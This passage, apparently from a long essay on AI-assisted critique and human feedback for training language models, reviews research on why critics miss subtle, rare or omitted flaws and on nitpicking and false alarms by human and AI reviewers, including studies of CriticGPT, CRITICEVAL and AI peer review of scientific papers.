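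An obvious flaw could make a critic report more errors elsewhere in the answer, whereas satisfaction of search predicts fewer. Some of the extra reports would be false alarms. A written critique may limit these, because the critic has to say which statement is wrong instead of ticking a box. But it doesn't protect against an assertive tone, because a critic who believes a false statement won't report it. Overall ratings don't avoid this problem either. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated its quality, although they couldn't tell which caused the other.

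Later work on overseeing AI describes similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style or its citations as a sign of accuracy. It also describes experienced developers who assumed that code was correct once it had passed its automated tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, a program that writes software largely on its own. The participants were confident but missed defects that had no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. These findings fit the idea that people check work less closely when it looks sound, but they don't isolate the effect of tone, as the experiment by Hosking and colleagues did.

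### Rare flaws

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) raised this concern in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* because weapons in luggage and tumours in mammograms are both rare. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their experiment missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

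This low-prevalence effect has replicated well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices.

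Boredom may explain much of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays of letters for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups.

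A type of flaw can also be rare even when flaws in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on players who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An annotator who corrects clumsy sentences all day may likewise miss an invented court case in one of the answers.

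The effect matters more as models improve and flawed answers become rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that critics of 1,000 answers missed flawed ones at the rates from the 2005 experiment. They would overlook 35 if 500 answers were flawed and 3 if 10 were flawed, so recall would fall from 93% to 70% even though fewer errors got through in total. A developer who had measured recall when half the answers were flawed would expect critics to overlook less than one of those ten. Experiments with planted errors may also overstate how much critics find in ordinary work, because a critic who sees a flaw in nearly every text has reason to keep searching.

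These numbers may not apply to critiques, for two reasons. First, people in most of the experiments judged whether a target was present, while a critic of a long answer can nearly always find something to mention. For critiques, it is the rarity of serious flaws that matters, and critics may fill the space with small ones. Second, Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which annotators seldom do. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and they began to include borderline cases in the rare category. A critic of very good answers might similarly start to count trivial points as flaws. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found that people missed targets more often when they were rare.

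### The same error, alone or beside another

A direct test for written critiques would copy the design with the hidden faces. Researchers would take an answer with one subtle error and make a second version with a blatant error added elsewhere. They would randomly assign each critic to one version and compare how many in each group report the subtle error. The subtle error must have the same wording and position in both versions, and the blatant error must not reveal it.

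The experiments on summaries, code and medical papers described earlier did not make this comparison. Schroter and colleagues, for example, put all nine major errors into every copy of a paper, so their results can't show whether reviewers would have caught more of them if each copy had contained only one. Researchers also can't use existing critiques to check how often critics who named an obvious flaw went on to name a subtle one. That would repeat the mistake Becker and colleagues identified, and differences between diligent and careless critics would distort the result further.

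To help separate the explanations, researchers could add a third version with only the blatant error. This would show how often critics complain about the passage even when it doesn't contain the subtle error. They could also record how long critics keep reviewing after their first comment, then point out the subtle error and ask whether they had noticed it.

| What the blatant error does to critics | Reports of the subtle error | Other signs |
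|---|---|---|
| They stop early | Fewer | Less time spent after the first comment |
| They become reluctant to report more | Fewer | They say afterwards that they had noticed it; fewer false alarms |
| They form a bad impression of the answer | More | More false alarms |

Two of these effects could cancel out, so an unchanged detection rate wouldn't prove that the blatant error had no influence. Researchers should also place the blatant error before the subtle one in some texts and after it in others, because readers go through a text in order. If critics found the subtle error 27% of the time when it was alone and 22% of the time beside a blatant one, researchers would need more than 1,100 independent critiques of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing the low-prevalence effect would take a separate experiment that varies how many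 answers contain a serious flaw.

### What instructions can correct

An instruction such as "list every flaw" should help critics who would otherwise stop after finding grounds to reject the answer, or leave out smaller points because the large one seems decisive. But the participants who looked for hidden faces knew that a scene could contain two and were told to find them all, and they still missed more hard faces when an easy one was present. Leading people to expect more targets may not help either. In *Great expectations*, a study of how initial instructions affect visual search, people led to expect more targets found both targets in a display 53.1% of the time, against 56.2% for those led to expect fewer, a difference that wasn't significant.

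Checklists have a poor record against satisfaction of search in radiology. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum) found no satisfaction-of-search effect when readers used a checklist, but those readers were less accurate than readers who described their search aloud (0.68 against 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Checklist users had to look away from the image, so *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016) tested a spoken checklist. Radiologists remained just as reluctant to report further abnormalities. A checklist for text might do better if it prescribes actions, such as redoing each sum, instead of only directing attention to parts of the answer.

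Instructions also do little to counter first impressions. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to judge each type of error separately, and explained that an irrelevant answer with correct facts should pass on factual accuracy. Annotators still marked irrelevant answers down on factual accuracy. Instructions can't supply missing knowledge either, or keep someone attentive through hours of nearly flawless answers. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to counter the low-prevalence effect, and only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That change, inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, also raised false alarms. Annotation managers could imitate it with batches of planted errors, at the risk of training critics to see flaws that aren't there.

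Changing the task may work better than changing the instructions. In one experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, the search ended as soon as people found the first target, and the display reappeared later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as when it had been the only one from the start. The equivalent for a critique would be to correct the obvious flaw, then give the answer to a critic again.

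## Noticing what an answer leaves out

Correcting an answer's obvious flaws and giving it to a critic again helps only if the critic can find the remaining flaws by reading. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for detecting omissions in machine-written summaries, points out that an omitted fact, unlike an invented claim, leaves no passage to check.

A critic therefore has to work out what a complete answer would contain before looking for gaps. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for summaries of hospital records, splits the task into two judgements: whether a piece of information belongs in the summary, and whether the summary includes it. The second judgement is fairly mechanical once the first is made. To make the first, the method estimates how likely a clinician would be to include the information, based on clinicians' past summaries.

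However, experts' writing is an unreliable standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and in the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. A concise note can rightly leave things out, but a program that learns from such notes may also learn to omit what clinicians habitually forget. It is also not obvious which omissions matter. Two AI models that graded the importance of the same details agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). Agreement was higher with a written rubric (0.66), but that test used a different pair of models and different details.

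Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of medical notes drafted by AI, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

### Omission neglect

Consumer psychologists have studied how people judge products from incomplete descriptions. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, use the term "omission neglect" for people's frequent failure to notice missing information.

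In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) had 98 business students read a radio transcript that praised three attributes of a car, such as its reliability. The students then divided 100 percentage points among a list of attributes, according to how much each should count in judging a car. One group's list had only the three attributes from the transcript, while the other group's list had those three and six more. Both lists ended with "all other attributes", so students could give weight to things the list didn't mention. The students then rated the car on scales from −4 to +4.

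| | List of three | List of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the three attributes in the transcript | 80.8% | 34.7% |
| Weight left for everything else | 19.2% | 65.3% |
| Average rating of the car | 1.65 | 0.31 |

Students with the short list could have put the weight of the six missing attributes under "all other attributes", but they mostly gave it to the three they could see. The long list contained no extra information about the car, yet students rated the car much lower with it, presumably because the list reminded them how much they didn't know.

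The students may have assumed that a speaker mentions whatever is most relevant, an explanation that Sanbonmatsu and colleagues discuss. This assumption is often reasonable in conversation. The students were also rating a car, not looking for gaps in its description. An annotator who gives an answer an overall score is in much the same position, but a critic told to report missing content has more reason to think about what is missing.

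Knowledge of the subject seems to help. In another experiment, students read about four attributes of a bicycle and then listed the attributes that matter most in any bicycle. Those who knew little about bicycles named an average of 2.31 attributes from the description they had read and 1.00 from a description they had not seen. Among the 18 students who knew a lot, the difference was smaller (2.22 against 1.78) and not significant. Annotators without expertise may likewise let an answer determine what they think the question was about. If an answer covers the cost and schedule of a building project, they will check those but may never ask about permits.

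### Reporting gaps in trial papers

CONSORT, a published standard in medical research, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, so researchers can count what is missing from a real paper without planting flaws in it. Moher and Altman (2015), in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, state that peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials.

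Their source is *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014), which compared the first and last submitted versions of 93 trial reports in journals that publish their reviews. The paper does not give the figure of a fifth, but its counts for four basic items of method work out to about that.

| Item | Added during review | Missing from both versions |
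|---|---|---|
| How the researchers generated the random sequence | 11 | 35 |
| How they concealed upcoming assignments | 9 | 50 |
| Whether the study was blinded | 11 | 46 |
| How they calculated the sample size | 9 | 32 |
| Total | 40 | 163 |

Authors filled 40 of the 203 gaps, or 20%. This only approximates the reviewers' recall, because authors may have added some items unprompted or at an editor's request, and in 16 cases they made no change in response to a reviewer's comment. All the papers were eventually published, so the sample also excludes any that reviewers rejected for being incomplete. Still, two or more reviewers usually read each paper, and most of the gaps in these items remained. Hopewell and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 minutes to check each paper against the CONSORT items, so the reviewers' problem was probably not that the gaps were hard to verify.

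### Checklists

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a checklist helps. The participants were 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial report, and each received one manuscript. After a training module, they used an online tool called COBPeer to answer yes-or-no questions about specific pieces of information in eight areas of CONSORT. For a ninth item, they checked whether the paper's main outcome differed from the one registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared their answers with the reviews that journals had already obtained for the same manuscripts. Two experienced reviewers of medical evidence determined the correct answers.

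| | Usual review | COBPeer users |
|---|---|---|
| Items classified correctly, out of 9 | 5.03 | 6.39 |
| Problems reported, out of 421 | 80 | 352 |
| Sound items reported as problems, out of 650 | 131 | 241 |

The two scores out of nine make the groups look closer than they were. Most items had no problem, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 5.46, more than the usual reviewers did. The usual reviewers raised concerns about 19% of the items that had a problem and 20% of those that had none. Their comments on these topics were therefore almost unrelated to whether anything important was missing, although some of the false alarms may have been reasonable requests for more detail. COBPeer users caught 84% of the problems. They also raised more false alarms, but a larger share of their reports was correct (59% against 38%).

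The two groups were different people doing different jobs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the checklist. COBPeer users had training, knew they were in a study and had a single task. The usual reviewers also had to judge the science, and nobody had asked them specifically to check the reporting. On the other hand, the journals averaged 2.5 reviewers per paper, and Chauvin and colleagues counted a problem as found if any of them mentioned it.

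The COBPeer checklist worked best for questions with a clear answer. Its users caught 89% of the papers with incomplete trial registration details and wrongly faulted only 5% of the others. For reporting of a treatment's harms, they caught 97% of the incomplete papers but also faulted 92% of the adequate ones. The tool counted an area as incomplete if a single piece of information was missing, whereas the experts objected only if they judged that the gap would hinder someone summarising the evidence.

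Sending reviewers a checklist isn't enough. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials, described in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, in which journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to check for each. Reviewers in one trial read reports of results, and those in the other read plans for future trials.

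| | Items adequately reported, with reminder | Items adequately reported, without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 243 published reports of results | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| 178 published trial plans | 46.1% | 45.6% |

Neither difference was significant. Speich and colleagues measured what appeared in the published articles, so they can't tell whether reviewers ignored the email or authors ignored the reviewers. But an email is easy to skim, whereas COBPeer users had to answer every question.

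Experiments with AI judges also suggest that judges notice more omissions when they have to give a verdict on each fact. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges medical notes from which they had removed a known fact, along with transcripts of the consultations. The judges did poorly when asked to look for problems in general, and better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. Having a list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and giving a separate verdict on every fact accounted for the rest. Even then, the two best methods flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission.

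Both methods failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. In one example, the researchers deleted an examination finding from the examination section, but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it. Nearly a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place, so such partial omissions could be common. A human critic who checks only whether a fact is mentioned could easily make the same mistake.

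Checklists are harder to apply to a chatbot's answers, because people ask chatbots about so many subjects and few requests have an equivalent of CONSORT. Someone has to write a list for each request or type of request, and critics who rely on it will probably miss whatever its author forgot.

### Human and machine reviewers

Suggestions from a model can work like a checklist. When Saunders and colleagues gave annotators a model's suggestions, comments about missing content increased the most. But most of the suggestions were about missing content, so the result doesn't prove that people most need help noticing omissions.

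Newer models still have trouble finding omissions on their own. Fox and colleagues measured how often AI judges scored a flawed medical note below an otherwise identical sound one. Random guessing would do this half the time. Eight judge designs succeeded in 79 to 94% of cases when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting it. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the registration details and a statement that the researchers had disclosed all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses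 and reported only the ones that worked.

Litvak writes that a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about this, but no human reviewers took part in the test. The peer reviewers whom Hopewell and colleagues studied let comparable gaps through most of the time. The hardest errors were deletions, which is unsurprising because Litvak had turned to deletions after the errors in a first version of the test were too easy. The paper doesn't give the number of deletions among the 100 errors, so we can't calculate what share of them the systems caught.

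A study of real reviews seems to show that people are much better than AI reviewers at noticing what is missing. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to agent instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. Human reviewers pointed out something missing, such as a rule, a command or an example, in 24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% for AI reviewers. The AI reviewers commented more on formatting and on conflicts with other files.

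These percentages measure how many of the reviewers' comments concern omissions, not how many of the omissions they found. Suppose a reviewer writes eight comments, two of them about missing material, on a file that lacks ten things it should contain. A quarter of the comments concern omissions, but the reviewer has found only a fifth of the omissions. Nobody listed everything that the instruction files should have contained, so the recall of the human reviewers in this study is unknown. They could have missed as many gaps as the peer reviewers of medical trials did.

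Yang and colleagues also ran three AI coding agents on the files and checked how many of the human reviewers' concerns they raised. The agents raised between 5 and 27 of the 648 concerns about missing material (0.8 to 4.2%). They raised a similarly low share of all the human concerns (1.3 to 3.9%), so this test doesn't show that they are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Because it used human comments as the answer key, the test also could not reveal gaps that people had overlooked.

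The human reviewers may have raised omissions so often because they already had a rough idea of what the file should say. People who work on a project know which commands a newcomer needs and which mistakes the last one made. Doctors may have a similar advantage. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in medical notes, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors, and conclude that omissions are especially difficult for machine judges rather than for reviewers in general. That may be true of medical notes, whose usual contents every physician knows, but an annotator judging answers on unfamiliar subjects doesn't have similar knowledge of what they should contain.

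### Gaps that two answers share

A second answer can show an annotator part of what a complete answer would include. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a question about how to remove mould from a bathroom wall with bleach.

| What a complete answer would contain | Answer A | Answer B | Can the comparison reveal a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to dilute the bleach | Present | Present | No gap |
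| Open a window | Missing | Present | Yes, in A |
| Never mix bleach with other cleaners | Missing | Missing | No |

An annotator who reads only A may not think of ventilation, but one who also reads B can easily notice that A leaves out the advice to open a window. The annotator will probably, and rightly, choose B. Neither answer mentions that bleach can release toxic gas when mixed with some other cleaners, so comparing them doesn't help the annotator notice this more dangerous omission. Even an annotator who knows about the danger can't report it by choosing A or B. A critique of either answer could mention it, if the critic thinks of it.

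Another experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues shows that comparison can help people notice missing information. Some of the 83 students read only about a car with three good attributes. The others also read about a second car with six good attributes that the first description didn't mention. The first car's average rating was 1.29 when students saw it alone and 0.66 when they saw it with the second. Students who saw only the first car also considered its attributes more important than the missing ones, while those who saw both cars did not. But the researchers had chosen the second description to fill the gaps in the first. They did not test two cars with the same information missing, and there is no reason to expect that a second car would help in that case.

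Pairs of answers used to train a chatbot often come from the same model, so both are likely to leave out the same things. If the model hasn't learned to warn about mixing cleaners, it will tend to omit the warning from both answers. Adding more answers from the same model would help only if one of them included the warning.

Nvidia's annotators could look at two answers before finalising their comments on either, so they had a chance to notice anything that only one of them left out. To catch gaps that both answers share, annotators could also write down what a good answer should contain before reading any. The car experiments give this idea some support, since students judged more cautiously when they had a fuller list of attributes. But the researchers supplied that list, and annotators writing their own would miss anything they didn't know, such as the danger of mixing cleaners.

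## Minor complaints, matters of style and false alarms

Surface faults, such as repetition and spelling mistakes, are tempting to report because the critic can see them on the page without redoing a sum or looking anything up. Complaining about them is also safe, because nobody can easily prove that a sentence isn't clumsy. It takes no knowledge of the subject either. An annotator who has never heard that bleach can release toxic gas can still notice these faults in an answer about mould.

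If this explanation is right, critics should report a larger share of the surface faults in a text than of the serious ones. The best-known evidence comes from code review, and it doesn't quite measure that.

### What code reviewers report

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the findings of nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and 23 meetings of student programmers. The company's reviewers found 388 defects and the students found 371. Some defects could make the program fail when run, while others only made the code harder to understand, change or extend. Excluding false alarms, these maintainability problems made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'.

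Beller and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, found a similar ratio, about 75 to 25, in over 1,400 changes to reviewed code from two open-source projects. They counted code changes rather than review comments, so their figure leaves out complaints that nobody acted on.

Most maintainability problems are not matters of style, so these numbers do not prove that reviewers fuss over style and miss bugs. In the reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, only about 10% of maintainability problems concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. That is roughly 7% of everything the reviewers found. Names, comments and other documentation accounted for about a third of the maintainability problems at the company and almost half among the students. The rest, 55% at the company and 44% among the students, concerned the structure of the code, for example a function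 in the wrong part of the program or a branch that could never run. The researchers describe layout problems as easy to detect, and automatic tools can fix nearly all of them, but some structural problems take inventiveness and a good knowledge of the project to find.

The students' comments were more superficial than the professionals'. The students pointed out unnecessary variables and header lines, while the company's reviewers more often proposed moving a function elsewhere or adding a new class. This fits the idea that critics comment on what they know enough to judge. However, the students were reviewing exercises that averaged 188 lines, and code that short has little structure to criticise.

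Many of these comments were also worth making. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two versions of a program that did the same thing, one less well structured than the other. Adding a feature to the less well-structured version took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. They add that looking for such problems makes little sense if nobody will change the code again. A complaint about a confusing variable name can therefore be useful for a product that a company will maintain for ten years, but a nitpick for a ten-line script that a chatbot user will run once.

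### Why a large share does not prove a bias

Programmers in both groups had tested their code before the review. Tests catch faults that make a program fail, but they can't catch maintainability problems such as a misleading name or a duplicated function. Testing had therefore removed many of the bugs before the reviewers saw the code, but none of the maintainability problems, so even an impartial reviewer would have found more maintainability problems than bugs.

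The following invented example shows why the share of comments can't settle the question.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability problems in the code | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, found by the reviewer | 18 (30%) | 15 (75%) |
| Bugs in the code | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, found by the reviewer | 6 (30%) | 5 (25%) |
| Maintainability problems as a share of findings | 75% | 75% |

The reviewer of program A is equally good at finding both kinds of fault. The reviewer of program B finds three quarters of the maintainability problems but only a quarter of the bugs, which is the bias the explanation predicts. Both reviewers produce the published ratio. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how many faults of each kind the code contained, for instance by planting some of both and comparing recall. The code-review studies used real reviews, so they can't provide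 this comparison.

The other evidence is weak and mixed. The students' checklist had 22 items about whether the program works and only 12 about maintainability. About 60% of the students used it, yet maintainability still dominated their findings. They may have been drawn to easier targets, or few bugs may have remained. But when Saunders and colleagues gave annotators a model's suggestions, minor criticisms were among those that increased the most. Annotators who worked alone had evidently left many small flaws unmentioned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people habitually fill their critiques with trivia. The drift towards style is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

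### Saying more and being right

Code reviewers also complain about faults that don't exist. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Siy and Votta's study of 130 review sessions, in which 22% of the findings were false alarms, 18% were faults that could cause a failure, and 60% concerned maintainability.

A thorough critic will raise some false alarms. After reading an answer, a critic usually has several suspicions of varying strength and has to decide which ones to write down. Suppose a critic has six suspicions, with chances of being correct of 95%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 15%. The table shows what the critic can expect from reporting only the strongest ones.

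| Suspicions reported | Real flaws | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest two | 1.85 | 0.15 | 93% |
| Strongest four | 3.05 | 0.95 | 76% |
| All six | 3.50 | 2.50 | 58% |

Each additional comment is less likely to identify a real flaw and more likely to be a false alarm. On average, the last two comments together add less than half a real flaw and more than one and a half false alarms. Whether they are worth including depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do and how easily the reader can check a doubtful complaint. A critic can avoid this trade-off only by getting better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones, for example by running the code.

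McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors' short code reviews were less complete than the models' but contained far fewer nitpicks and false alarms. CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT, though the researchers still considered its rate quite high.

One published sample, CriticGPT's full critique of the function that was supposed to open only files inside /safedir, includes examples of a model's nitpicks. CriticGPT found the security hole. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked for one that could write to them, and that its error messages might reveal sensitive information. The researchers note that it overstated how serious these other issues were.

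The comparison is somewhat biased in the contractors' favor, because raters judged whether a critique contained at least one nitpick or fake problem, not how many it contained. If every comment has a 10% chance of being a false alarm, 19% of critiques with two comments will contain at least one, compared with 41% of critiques with five. Short critiques would therefore score better even if people and models were equally reliable on each comment. Raters also agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught a known bug, presumably because deciding what is too minor to mention is partly a matter of taste.

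### Moving along the curve, and off it

McAleese and colleagues built a way to control how much their model critic says. They forced it to keep selecting passages of code to comment on, which produced 28 different critiques of each answer. A reward model, trained on raters' judgements of earlier critiques, then scored them. The researchers chose the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + *w* × number of passages criticised

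Critiques commented on about two passages on average with a small *w* and about five with a large one. For code with natural bugs, more complete critiques also contained more spurious claims. A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing *w*, without retraining the critic.

The researchers say they don't know which balance between precision and completeness would be best for training a language model on human feedback. Finding out would have meant collecting feedback and training a separate model for every setting, which was too expensive. Without the forced search, CriticGPT's critiques were more precise but could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's.

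The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than any setting of *w*, because they removed bad comments without making the critiques less complete. Their critiques had a lower rate of nitpicks and false alarms than the model's, but a higher rate than those of contractors working alone.

Even so, raters did not prefer the cleaner critiques more often. On natural bugs, they preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's unedited critiques 63% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Raters had instructions to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks, so either the remaining false alarms bothered them little or they didn't notice that others had been removed.

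### Similar results outside code

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared people with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on a wider range of tasks, including translation, summaries, general chat and mathematics. Both critiqued the same answers, and the researchers sorted the failures in these critiques into types. The table shows the types most relevant here, as a share of each critic's failures.

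| Failure | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses errors in the answer | 21.2% | 18.0% |
| Gives no suggestions, or poor ones | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| Calls correct content wrong | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant | 12.1% | 14.9% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that people write less complete critiques but make significantly fewer mistakes. The first claim is well supported. Their annotators wrote fewer comments than the models, and these were usually brief and general. In an earlier trial, annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes overlooked obvious or severe problems. General comments may be another way to avoid mistakes, since a remark that an answer "lacks detail" is almost never false.

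The second half does not follow from the table, which shows how each critic's failures divide up, not how many there were. People's critiques scored 5.6 out of 10 on average and GPT-4's scored 7.8, so people may well have had more failures in total. If people had 150 failures for every 100 of GPT-4's, they would have called correct content wrong 17 times to GPT-4's 16.

GPT-4 assigned those scores by comparing each critique with a reference that GPT-4 had drafted and people had revised. The revisers changed only about a quarter of the drafts, so GPT-4 probably favoured critiques like its own. When the same annotators graded answers with a number instead of words, their grades matched the reference grades slightly better than GPT-4's did (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.64). They may have judged the answers better than their short critiques suggest.

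### What scientists thought of each criticism

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, is a larger and more recent study that avoids both problems, because experts judged every criticism separately. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists and gave each one papers from their own field. The 82 papers, mostly from Nature Communications, came with the journals' original reviews. The researchers added reviews of the same manuscripts by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all since superseded. These models could open the supplementary files, run code and search the web.

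The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, which the scientists spent 469 hours rating. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

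The table divides each reviewer's criticisms into those that failed the first test, those that passed all three tests with the highest grade for significance, and those in between, which were correct but either minor or poorly supported.

| Reviewer | Incorrect or unclear | Correct, but minor or poorly supported | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 7.7% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
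| Lowest-rated human | 20.9% | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 26.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.3% | 30.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18.1% | 31.7% | 50.2% |

All three models made incorrect criticisms significantly more often than the top-rated human, as the experiments with code would suggest. But a significantly larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed every test than of the top-rated human's, while the other two models did not differ reliably from that human on this measure. The human reviewers had the most criticisms in the middle column. Lack of evidence explains little of this, since the scientists found the evidence sufficient for about nine in ten of the human criticisms they assessed. Most of these points must have been accurate but not very important, which is the clearest evidence so far that people nitpick.

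The human reviewers, however, could write as much as they liked, while the models were limited to five criticisms per paper. The average human review contained 8.8 criticisms, and the average AI review 4.2. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter standard for the models. It could equally have helped the models, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out typos and weak suspicions. Journal reviewers have a reason to include such points, since editors and authors also expect a list of small corrections. The longer human reviews also offered more of value in total. The scientists gave full marks to criticisms by top-rated humans 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2.

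Another result suggests that the limit mattered less than it might seem. The researchers later tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with limits of five and fifteen criticisms. With the higher limit it wrote about twice as many (7.4 against 3.6 per paper), but about the same share passed all three tests (95% against 94%). It also raised 42% of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made, up from 27%. But AI graders judged these criticisms, and these graders seem lenient. They passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on nearly the same set of papers, whereas the scientists had passed 60%.

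The scientists' ratings of significance are also not very reliable, since two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same grade only 60% of the time. They knew that some reviews came from AI, and the models' criticisms had a recognisable format, with a claim followed by quotations as evidence. That format may have made the criticisms look better supported, and any prejudice for or against AI could have affected the ratings.

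### Whether nitpicking is a human fault

People complained about trivial things less than the models did in the study of code, but more in the study of scientific papers. Part of the difference may be due to how much the critics wrote, since the contractors wrote fewer comments than the model critics, whereas the journal reviewers wrote about twice as many as the AI reviewers. Length also seems to have mattered among the lowest-rated human reviewers of papers. Of their criticisms, 36% passed all three tests when every paper counted equally, but only 29% when every criticism counted equally, so their longer reviews must have contained a smaller share of good points. For the top-rated reviewers, both figures were about 48%, so long reviews are not necessarily petty.

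AI reviewers also make minor complaints. In the study of scientific papers, the experts wrote 260 remarks about the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The most common criticism, with 54 remarks, was that the AI reviewer objected to something normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps them internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them. Another 46 remarks concerned demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Requests for more documentation or data sound expert, but a reviewer can make them, like corrections to commas, about almost any paper without knowing the field.

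The models also claimed that papers had left out material they contained, a problem described in 37 of the remarks. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, though the paper had corrected for it with an equation and several lines of explanation. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of what they have read when a paper comes with many files. A false alarm takes the author more work to deal with than a remark about style, since refuting it means searching the whole text again.

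Nitpicking is therefore not mainly a human fault. AI reviewers of agent instruction files also commented on formatting more often than people did. The greater problem with the paid annotators whose feedback trains language models is that they write too little, and discouraging small complaints may leave developers with even fewer comments about serious flaws. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same limit, for instance by asking journal reviewers for only their five most important criticisms. If most of the minor criticisms then disappeared, the task, rather than the reviewer, was causing them.

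## When annotators edit the answer instead

A critic can ask for more detail in a few words, but an editor has to find the details and write them. An annotator may know that a date is wrong without knowing the right one, or see that a program crashes without being able to fix it. The extra work also gives editors a reason to overlook faults that would be tedious to fix.

An edit gives the developer an improved answer and shows exactly which words changed, but not why. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), a study of how trained writers edit AI prose, one writer preferred "amplified" to "seemed to amplify" and explained in an email that "seem to" is inelegant unless the writer means to express doubt. The edit doesn't record that exception, so a model that learned only from such edits might cut "seemed to" from sentences where it belongs.

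### The HelpSteer3 pipeline

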